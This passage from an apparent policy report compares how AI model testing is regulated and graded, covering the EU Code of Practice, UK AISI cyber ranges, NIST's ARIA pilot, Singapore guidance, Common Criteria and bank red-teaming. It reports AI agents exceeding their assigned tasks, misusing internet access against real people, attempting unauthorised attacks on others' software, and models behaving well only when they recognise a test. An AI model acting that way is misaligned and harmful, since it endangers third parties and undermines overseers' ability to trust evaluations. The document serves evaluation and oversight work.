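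For rare faults, then, the AI Office depends on the rule that companies submit telling transcripts. That rule suits open-ended probing because a single conversation can be the whole finding, but the company decides which transcripts are telling. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and it would be sensible to do so whenever a report describes a long search but attaches only the required five transcripts from it.

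Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including "results and strategies", for at least ten years after release. "Strategies" could cover a charter and perhaps the lines of inquiry that testers abandoned. The Code doesn't mention stopping rules, so a reviewer may not learn whether a team had planned to stop when it did.

A signatory must revise its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for instance after a near miss or a development that undermines an evaluation's external validity. If someone discovers after release that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the signatory can't keep relying on the old scores. Even without such a finding, it must normally update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

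The public sees much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Outsiders therefore have to judge signatories' open-ended testing mostly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, and Anthropic's 2,300-session audit and OpenAI's adversarial auditing seem to be the sort of work Measure 3.2 is meant to cover. Their published accounts are more useful for learning what the auditors found than for checking how thoroughly they searched.

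### Protection for outside evaluators

Before release, Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires the company to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an "adequate number" of such evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, if any, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

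Outsiders who probe a model after release often have reason to worry about the company's reaction. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or by technical means such as cutting off their access, for testing the model or publishing what they find. Signatories also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, because doing so could make the tests useless for evaluating the next version.

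In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless there is an exceptional need, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk.

The protection has limits. The company chooses the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria, and people can disagree about how many evaluators are "adequate". An unselected researcher who finds a serious fault through an ordinary account may not be covered by the same promises.

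### When benchmark scores help excuse a model

A company can skip external evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when it has looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when it shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

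Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for this, and the model must meet all of them. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. And no known difference between the models, or other reasonable ground, may suggest a material increase in risk. The company may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

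The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. It also removes requirements other than the evaluation before release.

| | Ordinary model with systemic risk | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own evaluations, including open-ended testing | Required | Still required |
| External evaluation before release | Required, unless no qualified evaluator can be found | Not required |
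| Free access for external evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Six-monthly report updates for the company's most capable models | Normally required | Not required if exempt for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary for safety | Not required |

There is a reasonable case for an exemption of this kind. Good evaluators are scarce, and it would be wasteful to spend a month of their time on a smaller version of a model that others have already examined closely. For risks such as help with making weapons, a model with less knowledge than its predecessor is usually safer. The company also has to justify the exemption to the AI Office in its Model Report.

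The benchmark condition measures only capabilities. A smaller model can be less capable than its predecessor and still be more inclined to deceive its users, perhaps because the company trained it differently. That falls under the third condition, which concerns *known* differences. Open-ended probing by outsiders is one of the main ways such differences become known, and the exemption removes it both before and after release. The company's own open-ended testing remains, but the reason for having external evaluators is that they may find what the company's staff missed.

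Saturated or noisy benchmarks can also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of 198 questions correctly. If the results are treated as independent, the models' performance on similar questions could differ by as much as 8 points in either direction. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow this range. If a company could claim equality whenever it found no statistically significant difference, the smallest test would make that claim easiest.

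The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement errors and missing information. If applied properly, this should make it harder to use a noisy benchmark for an exemption, because the new model would have to score clearly lower. But the Code doesn't specify a number for the margin, and "light-weight" benchmarks are likely to be small.

The reference model can be one that completed the full assessment under the Code, or one that was already on the market before July 2025, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore qualify even if it never had the external evaluation that the new model is excused from. Companies won't be able to use these older models to exempt today's most capable models, which far exceed anything from early 2025, but they could use them to exempt cheaper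 models that many more people use. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate is especially useful for open-ended testing. If the AI Office doubts a company's search that found no problems, it can commission another, and would learn more from that than from a longer description of the first.

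This work takes skilled people. When the European Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years. They also worried that the office's staff were always working to urgent deadlines, with nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Their model for recruitment was the UK's AISI, which had hired technical experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind despite having no regulation to enforce.

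## How government testing institutes combine the two

AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's hacking tests, this is partly why AISI committed early to automated evaluations. Human experts then look more closely where the automated results are worrying. The institute has since added long tasks with a fixed goal but no prescribed method.

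### Automated tests first, experts later

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. It presents them as an ideal the institute was still working towards, so current practice may differ.

| Tier | What the testers do | What triggers it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | Nothing, since it comes first | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
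| Standard | Tune prompts by hand, devise new attacks, study individual successes and failures, and do some expert red teaming | Automated results suggest a relevant gain over earlier models | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with a study of how much the model helps people | A large jump in ability, or worrying results from the standard tier | Several weeks |

The experts probe in two ways. In scenario-based probing, they check whether the model will help with steps set out in advance, such as the stages of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a loose goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get. An expert usually tries each scenario only once, so the result is more like a single observation than an estimate of how often the model behaves that way.

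Work with people also informs the automated tests. Human experts' scores help calibrate the models that grade answers, and studies of people using AI help the institute decide what level of AI ability should cause concern. Automated tests can then check whether a model has reached that level with little effort. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone, because they don't resemble real use.

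The tiers save experts' time, but experts may never see a dangerous model that the automated tests miss. Suppose that, among models with a dangerous ability, automated tests would flag 80 per cent and experts would flag 90 per cent, and that the two methods' misses are unrelated. If experts examine only the models that the tests flag, the institute will find the ability in 72 per cent of the models that have it. If experts examine every model, the two methods together will find it in 98 per cent. The institute recognised that false negatives in a lower tier could be a problem, and called it an open question how far one tier's results can substitute for another's.

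The problem is worst for failures that nobody has written a test for. The online shop's agent scored 97 per cent on its fixed test, and a score that high would probably not have led to a day of probing. The EU's code avoids this by requiring open-ended testing regardless of benchmark results.

AISI also preregisters its tests. Before it gets access to a model, it writes down the methods, the scoring and the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. It also sets rules for elicitation, but leaves the final prompts and settings open because testers work these out on the model. The plan doesn't cover surprising discoveries, so testers have to add them to the report afterwards.

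### Cyber ranges

Many of AISI's automated hacking tests are Capture the Flag challenges, in which an agent must find a piece of data hidden in a computer system. The institute has tested models on 95 of them, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). On the hardest group, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

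A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers. The evaluator sets the agent's starting point and goal, but the agent chooses the route. This falls between a fixed test and open-ended probing. A program can check whether the agent reached the goal, and the evaluator can run another model from the same starting point, but nobody has to predict the steps in between.

The institute's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attack had 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times in ten, up from three in ten for the previous version. Ten attempts are very few, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, chance would split those successes at least as unevenly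 as six to three about 37 per cent of the time.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder range with no planted route. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

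Each model started on one machine that was connected to the network, but had no login details for the network. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and the models got no hints about how to do it. Zorz (2026) gives the median times and costs in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
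| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, served as the control.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves in a network designed to resist them. One success would nearly answer that question, and the other runs show that the success was not luck. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a true success rate below about 78 per cent.

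That rate applies only to this network because all 12 runs repeated the same task. The simulated network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a modern company.

The network's machines had automated protection, but there was no security team or AI system to respond to an attack while the models worked. The institute had also turned off one group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation and the models' own cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect public use. The models might do even better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them.

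An error in the range's network configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, without first breaking into the outer ones as the institute had intended. Repeating the runs couldn't correct for this, because every run on the faulty network had the same advantage. The result is still strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from a favourable starting position, but weaker evidence that they could have got in from the intended one. If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty network, its failures show that the error alone didn't make the task easy.

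An evaluator who checked only the expected steps might never have learned of the mistake. But letting a model choose its own route makes its progress harder to score. An evaluator can say that a model got halfway along a planted 32-step route, but "halfway" has no obvious meaning in Zero Energy, where a model that seems stuck may be one step from success by a route nobody has considered. AISI's early guidance had favoured partial credit as advance warning of a dangerous ability. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said after the Zero Energy results that he had expected the range to last much longer.

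### When agents go outside the test

Agents that are free to choose their own approach can also act outside the test. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and they misused it in a small number of runs.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) lists three changes the institute made before restarting most of its work: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of the runs, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. Limiting internet access may cause a test to understate what an agent could do, because a real attacker would use the internet.

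On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially as risks now arise during a model's development. The institute called for new technical practices and controls, which it wants to work out with developers. It isn't trying to make them compulsory, but they could later inform formal standards. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs during development, however well the evaluator combines open-ended probing with standardized testing.

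The US government published related advice the same month. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence, and telling the government and anyone affected. The evidence would also be useful to a reviewer, because an agent leaving its assigned task is a finding even if the evaluator was trying to measure something else.

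### NIST's ARIA pilot

AISI runs its tests in sequence and leaves people to weigh the results together, while NIST has tried to combine test results into a score. In its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) pilot, NIST (2025) tested applications in three ways on everyday tasks that stood in for more serious risks. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips, and discuss a television series without giving away the plot. The last task was a harmless substitute for protecting private or dangerous information.

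The three methods differed in how much the tester could choose. In model testing, the application received a set list of prompts. The meal planner's eight prompts all concerned hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy or a request for the meat "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, which it could do by suggesting a forbidden ingredient or withholding advice it should have given. In field testing, people planned any meal they wanted and sent as many messages as they liked.

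Seven annotators then judged 508 conversations. Of the 741 judgements on whether the application had broken a rule, 111 (about 15 per cent) were "unable to determine", even though the rules were fairly simple.

NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaire answers in what it calls a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, the three kinds of testing are further up, and a single score for one type of risk is near the top. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. The meal planner's tree, for the risk that the application is not valid and reliable, looked like this:

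| Kind of testing | Annotators' score | Testers' own ratings | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | – | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall | | | 6.30 |

In the published figures, the combined score for red teaming or field testing appears to be the average of the annotators' score and the testers' ratings. The overall score appears to be the highest score from the three types of testing. This also fits the other two example trees, where the television score (4.29) comes from field testing and the travel score (2.88) from red teaming.

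Taking the highest score is cautious because good results from two methods can't hide a bad result from the third. But it also makes the meal planner's overall score depend entirely on eight fixed prompts. A red teaming score of 0 or 6 would not have changed it. Averaging the three methods would have given 4.16 instead of 6.30, and a reader might well find 4.16 acceptable but 6.30 worrying. Neither number is wrong, but someone has to decide whether a bad result from one method should count in full, and readers can't tell from the final score that anyone made this decision.

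Lower down, averaging instead softens bad results. The 6.30 for model testing is the average of five scores, ranging from 9.00 on a question about risk to 4.24 on one about how useful the conversation was. A risky answer could therefore score better if it was also useful.

Small scoring choices can change which method determines the overall score. For the television task, the field testers' five ratings were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. The tree appears to use the middle value, 5.00, rather than the average, 3.33. With the average, the field-testing score would have fallen below the red-teaming score of 3.55, and the overall score would have been 3.55 instead of 4.29.

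Red teamers in the pilot reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, whether they had changed strategy, and whether they had come across harm outside the scenario. The first two answers give a rough success rate, although each tester had to decide what counted as one attack. The question about harm outside the scenario was the most likely to turn up something unexpected. However, the example trees use only the number of successful attacks and a rating of how relevant the replies were, so an alarming discovery about anything else would not have changed the scores.

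NIST decided after the testing which questions should count toward which score. It suggests making this decision during the design stage in future, which would make it harder to shape the tree around the results. It also plans to explore weights for the answers and to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final score, which matters a lot for a score based on eight prompts. NIST warns that the three applications' scores can't be compared, because each application did a different task.

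### Testing whole systems in more than one country

In its July 2026 guidance on testing whole systems, the Singapore AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to access the system the way users do and to reproduce its filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations, while keeping the test isolated from live services. For the shop's agent, that would mean using a copy of the order system that responds like the real one but can't pay out real money.

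When an agent can choose its own steps, the Singapore institute recommends scoring milestones and the system's final state. An evaluator might check that the agent updated a file correctly, whichever tool it used. Scoring the exact sequence of steps is fair only for agents with a set workflow. The institute also wants evaluators to compare what an agent did with what it claims to have done. A shop agent that tells a customer "your refund is on its way" without issuing one would fail this check, even if its reply reads well.

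A single finding has more influence under the guidance than in ARIA's trees. Evaluators identify some failures as unacceptable however well the system performs overall. If one occurs, the developer must fix it and the evaluator must test again. The shop's list of such failures would presumably include paying refunds on forged records. For qualities with no obvious pass mark, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same work or with similar products. Because evaluators write the list of unacceptable failures, it can omit ones they haven't imagined, and they will need to add these when probing reveals them.

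Institutes in different countries also want to get the same result from the same test. Singapore and South Korea examined how to set up a realistic environment in a joint test of AI agents. Institutes need to match more than the prompts. If one institute's copy of the shop stored earlier conversations and the other's didn't, the agent might accept a false claim in one country and reject it in the other. Both copies would also need the same tool responses and filters. A language model used as a judge can grade differently from one run to the next. Even with everything matched, ten runs in each country could easily produce six successes in one and three in the other by chance.

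The International Network hopes its shared guidance will make evaluations easier to compare, and AISI says the members' next set of best practices will focus particularly on agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists comparability as an open problem for whole systems, since results depend heavily on where and how people use the product. Countries may find it easier to agree on individual failures, which a second institute can replay.

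### What the institutes publish

AISI used to publish much less. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported in February of that year that the institute would not disclose detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. It now publishes scores from its fixed tests and, for Zero Energy, the design, number of runs, costs and known flaws. It also writes up single cases, such as an investigation, published on 23 October 2026, into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through other people's software during the institute's own incident.

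| | From fixed tests | From open-ended or free-route work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Pass rates and whether differences exceed the margin of error | Successes per number of runs, time, cost and limitations for ranges; case studies of incidents |
| NIST's ARIA pilot | Every prompt, and scores without error margins | Testers' instructions and questionnaires, and scores without error margins |
| Singapore's guidance | Advice on choosing test cases and measures | Advice on milestones, reading logs and unacceptable failures |
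| US voluntary cyber-testing framework | No public document or metrics | No public document or metrics |

An outsider could rerun ARIA's fixed prompts. The instructions to its red teamers are also public, but another group following them would have different conversations. AISI's range results are easier to interpret than a red team's count of findings, because each run starts the same way and uses the same definition of success. Outsiders would still need access to the range to check those results.

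The White House hasn't published its August 2026 framework, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have to pass set tasks, face skilled attackers or do both. They also can't tell what a good result would prove. AISI, by contrast, published the limits of a sensitive cyber test, along with a mistake of its own.

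## How security certification grades open-ended attack testing

AISI publishes what models did in its cyber ranges but doesn't issue certificates based on the results. Two other regimes formally recognize improvised attack testing. The Common Criteria, used for security products, scores how much effort an attack takes and certifies that a product resists attackers up to a stated level. The EU's tests of large banks have no pass mark, and the authorities attest only that the test was done properly.

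### Set tasks and free search

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A vendor states what its product protects, an approved laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The standard's manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), describes the minimum tasks an evaluator must perform.

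The manual's verbs indicate how much judgement a task needs. It uses "check" for a simple comparison that takes no expertise and "examine" for expert analysis. Many tasks leave the evaluator little freedom, such as confirming that the product is the exact version named in the vendor's claim, installing it using only the vendor's instructions, and reviewing how much the developer's own tests covered.

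Alongside these tasks, the evaluator looks for ways to break the product. At most levels this begins with searching public sources for known weaknesses and reading the design documents. The evaluator then guesses at flaws and ranks them by how likely each is to exist, how hard it would be to exploit and how much control it would give an attacker. The evaluator writes a penetration test, an authorised attack, for each of the most promising flaws. Each write-up must be detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the attack and get an equivalent result. The evaluator may improvise further attacks if a result suggests them, but must record them.

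There are five levels of this work, which the standard labels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

| Level | How the evaluator searches for flaws | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public information | Basic |
| 2 | Design documents as well, in no set order | Basic |
| 3 | Design documents, concentrating on areas that raised concern | Enhanced-Basic |
| 4 | A planned search of all the design evidence | Moderate |
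| 5 | A planned search of all the design evidence | High |

Evaluators plan more of the search for flaws at the higher levels. At level 3, they may not be able to describe their steps in advance, because each discovery can redirect the search, so they report the steps afterwards. At levels 4 and 5, they must specify beforehand which documents they will study, how they will study them, and what kinds of flaw they will look for.

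Some ideas can't be planned at any level, as when a document reminds the evaluator of a flaw in a similar product. According to the manual, this way of finding flaws is "not reproducible in approach", but good documentation should make the conclusions repeatable. That is reasonable when the evaluator finds a flaw, but harder to believe when they find none, because another evaluator might have remembered a different product.

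### Scoring an attack

When an attack works, the evaluator estimates how much it would demand of a real attacker. The manual gives points for five factors, and this table shows some of the values.

| Factor | Least demanding | In between | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and exploit it | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
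| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 | Known to a few insiders: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Less than a month's access: 4 | A month or more: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-made kinds: 9 |

A total of up to 9 points means an attacker with Basic potential could succeed. Enhanced-Basic covers 10 to 13 points, Moderate 14 to 19 and High 20 to 24. A product fails if a successful attack falls within the range it is supposed to resist.

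Suppose an evaluator breaks into a payment terminal. The attack takes an expert three weeks, a document that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement, two weeks with the terminal and some specialised equipment. The total is

4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21.

The terminal therefore fails level 5, but this attack wouldn't stop it from meeting level 4. If someone later posted the document online, the total would drop to 18 and the unchanged terminal would fail level 4 too.

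Evaluators can sometimes score an attack without carrying it out. The manual gives the example of a system with passcodes of at least four digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences. That leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The system allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker would need about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack a total of 1, although its table would add another point for the "easy" access it assumes. The passcodes would fail every level with either total.

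The point values are conventions. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose intermediate values or adjust them for a particular technology. Weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be easier to exploit together. Shared guidance for particular technologies helps laboratories score attacks consistently. For example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a guide to scoring attacks on hardware at level 5, with examples of attack methods.

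An attack that takes more effort than the product must resist doesn't make the product fail, but the evaluator reports it as a residual vulnerability. The Swedish certification body, FMV, requires these reports only for attacks in the next category up, because evaluators typically won't recognise that much harder attacks are possible. A level 2 certificate is therefore almost no evidence about what an expert with six months could do. But it is much clearer than a red team's report of no problems, because a buyer knows what kind of attacker the evaluator had in mind.

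### The US move to set test activities

Attack scoring leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, decided to rely less on that judgement. Vendors used to choose one of seven general assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. According to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a vendor's guide, in 2013 NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on these levels because it wanted "achievable, repeatable, testable" results.

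NIAP now uses protection profiles, each listing the security requirements for one type of product. The template for these profiles, Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ*, requires exact conformance, meaning the vendor claims the profile's requirements and adds only options the profile offers. Evaluators perform set activities for individual requirements, along with tasks from the general manual.

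The main gain is consistency. If two laboratories test two firewalls with the same activities, a buyer can compare the results more easily. The product evaluation company atsec (2013) argued that it made little sense for evaluators to follow a "vague" calculation of attack potential when profile writers could tailor the activities to the technology. It expected evaluations to become more objective.

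Critics complained that the new profiles were less secure. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* replies that the set activities arguably demand more testing and design information than an evaluation slightly above EAL2, and that some of the design information appears to match EAL4. Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors get certified, has an interest in buyers respecting the new certificates, and its reply is mostly about the amount of work. More set activities won't find a flaw that the profile's writers didn't foresee, but an evaluator with a week to test freely might. The general manual's tasks still apply, so the US scheme has reduced this freedom without removing it. A count of the flaws found in certified products before and after 2013 would be better evidence than either side's argument.

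The US approach has since become part of the international standard, whose 2022 edition includes exact conformance. NIAP edited the rules for this type of conformance in the Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), and other countries in the recognition agreement accept the resulting certificates. ISO/IEC (2022) describes two approaches within the 2022 edition, attack-based and specification-based evaluation. During the changeover, new exact-conformance evaluations can use the previous edition until 31 December 2026, according to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024).

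The European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) is also meant to make attack testing more predictable. It keeps attack scoring, defines how skilled the evaluators must be and estimates the work for each task, so that a laboratory can plan an evaluation of fixed length. However, the same number of days allows a less thorough search of a complicated product than of a simple one.

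### Attacking a bank with its permission

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It requires selected financial firms, including the largest banks, to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack the firm, using the live systems that customers rely on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed legal requirements. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), written for voluntary tests as well, explains how to carry out such a test.

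A bank first lists its critical or important functions, such as making payments, and explains why it has left any of them out of the test. For the rest, it sets "flags", the targets in its computer systems that the testers will try to reach. Its board and the authority overseeing the test must both approve the scope.

An outside intelligence firm then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, and proposes attack scenarios. The bank chooses at least three, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One may use a method that nobody has seen yet. A reviewer can therefore see why the testers looked where they did, whereas the shop's tester could have given no reason beyond a hunch.

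An external testing team needs a manager with at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. The testing firm must supply five references and carry insurance. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find a qualified team may hire a less experienced one if it takes and records measures to reduce the risk. Some financial firms may use their own staff with the authority's approval, as long as they use external testers for every third test, but the most important banks in the euro area must always use external testers. Experience is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to how often a team would find a real fault.

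The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and only a small "control team" at the bank knows about it. The European Commission explains that security staff would probably be more alert if they knew, which would distort the result. AI evaluators have the same problem when models recognise a test, but they can't solve it by keeping the test secret from employees.

The testers write a plan, including the routes they expect to take, and the authority approves it. But the ECB tells them the scenarios are "not a prescriptive playbook", and that they should find another route if something blocks them. They log everything they do and report progress weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that a strong outer defence doesn't use up all the testing time. The leg-up goes in the log so readers won't think the testers got in unaided. The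 configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy range accidentally gave the models a leg-up.

### Joint review and repair

The testers have four weeks to write their report. It must list the flags they reached and those they didn't, the routes that worked and those that failed, any departures from the plan and any leg-ups. The EU's code for AI models does not explicitly require reporting of failed lines of attack.

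The bank's defenders, who have now learned about the test, write their own report, matching each step of the attack with what they detected and the relevant log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams replay it together and discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time. The defenders can ask what the testers would have tried next, which the logs can't show. The teams also hold a "purple teaming" exercise, in which they work together on vulnerabilities from the test and on questions that the testers didn't get to.

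The authority checks both reports, and the bank then has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, its expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. An attack that succeeded on one server may have the same cause as weaknesses on fifty others, so fixing only the route the testers used could leave those other servers vulnerable.

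### An attestation instead of a pass mark

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. It gives the dates of the test, the functions in scope and any that went untested, the length of the attack, whether the bank used internal testers, and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include any findings, so a bank can get the same attestation regardless of how many flags the testers reached.

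The ECB says that the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'" because its purpose is to help the bank learn. A pass mark would also give the bank a reason to choose a narrow scope, hire weak testers or refuse to help them when they get stuck. The bank earns its attestation by allowing a serious attack, whatever the attackers find.

The ECB is the authority for the most important banks in the euro area. According to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), it can end a test that breaks the rules, require the bank to repeat it or, in exceptional cases, refuse to issue an attestation. An independent test manager follows each test and warns the bank about problems early enough to correct them. Following the test as it happens gives much stronger evidence of a proper search than a report that the authority sees only afterwards.

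The attestation lets authorities in other countries recognise the test instead of ordering another, but it shows almost nothing about how secure the bank is. Supervisors need the summary and the repair plan to judge that, and even these describe what the ECB calls "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

The two regimes deal with the main weaknesses of open-ended testing in different ways:

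| Weakness | Common Criteria | Bank tests |
|---|---|---|
| Testers may look in the wrong places | They search the design documents, with a plan at the higher levels | They attack important functions, guided by threat intelligence |
| Testers may lack skill | The certification body monitors evaluators' knowledge | Testers need set years of experience and references |
| Testers may stop too early | The depth of search depends on the level | The attack lasts at least 12 weeks |
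| Outsiders can't repeat the search | They can repeat each written-up attack | Attackers and defenders replay the logged steps |
| A finding is hard to weigh | Evaluators score the effort it took | Testers rate how critical it is, and the bank plans a repair |
| A search may find nothing | The certificate covers only attackers up to a stated level | The attestation covers only how the parties ran the test |

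### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI evaluators could adopt several of these practices fairly easily, including tester qualifications, approved scopes and reports of failed attacks. Attack scoring is harder to adopt because AI testing has no agreed scale of effort. On the Common Criteria scale, the shop's forged transcript scores 0 because a layman can write one in less than a day on an ordinary computer, with no inside knowledge and unlimited access to the chat window. That score is fair, but an attack that took an expert a week under otherwise identical conditions would score only 7, which is in the same Basic category as a trick that any customer might stumble on.

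The manual's basic scoring model also leaves out attacks that depend on an unlikely chance event. These attacks matter a great deal for language models because an attacker can keep trying. An AI scale would have to count attempts and computing costs as well as human time.

AI is also changing how much effort it takes to attack ordinary software. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardened network in less than a day. If a layman could get the same work from a model without safeguards, an attack that used to earn points for an expert's skill and several weeks of labour would earn none for either. Certifiers may have to revise how they score attacks on firewalls before they agree on how to score attacks on chatbots.

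Frequent model changes can also make test findings out of date. A Common Criteria evaluator tests one exact version of a product. A bank test can take 30 weeks from the first day of the attack to the repair plan, not counting preparation or the time the authority spends checking reports. Banks change their software too, but usually a piece at a time. When the shop's vendor replaces the language model, the agent may respond differently to every prompt. Few companies could afford a 12-week attack on every release.

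Both regimes are also mainly about attackers, but many AI harms happen without one. An honest customer who misremembered a conversation could get the same unearned discount as the shop's tester. To assess that failure, the shop needs to know how often customers make such mistakes, and a score for the attacker's effort would be meaningless. The Common Criteria manual covers some innocent errors, such as setting up a product wrongly because its instructions are incomplete, but it treats them as ways for a product to become insecure.

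The system can also cause the harm itself. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. An intelligence firm that studies criminals and hostile states would have had little reason to suggest that scenario, except perhaps as the speculative one.

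## How an AI assurance verdict can give credit to both

Unlike the banks, AI companies have no established way to earn credit for allowing a serious search, and the obvious ways to give that credit would encourage bad testing. A verdict that counts both fixed tests and open-ended probing has to take into account what companies and testers will do to get a good result.

### What each reward encourages

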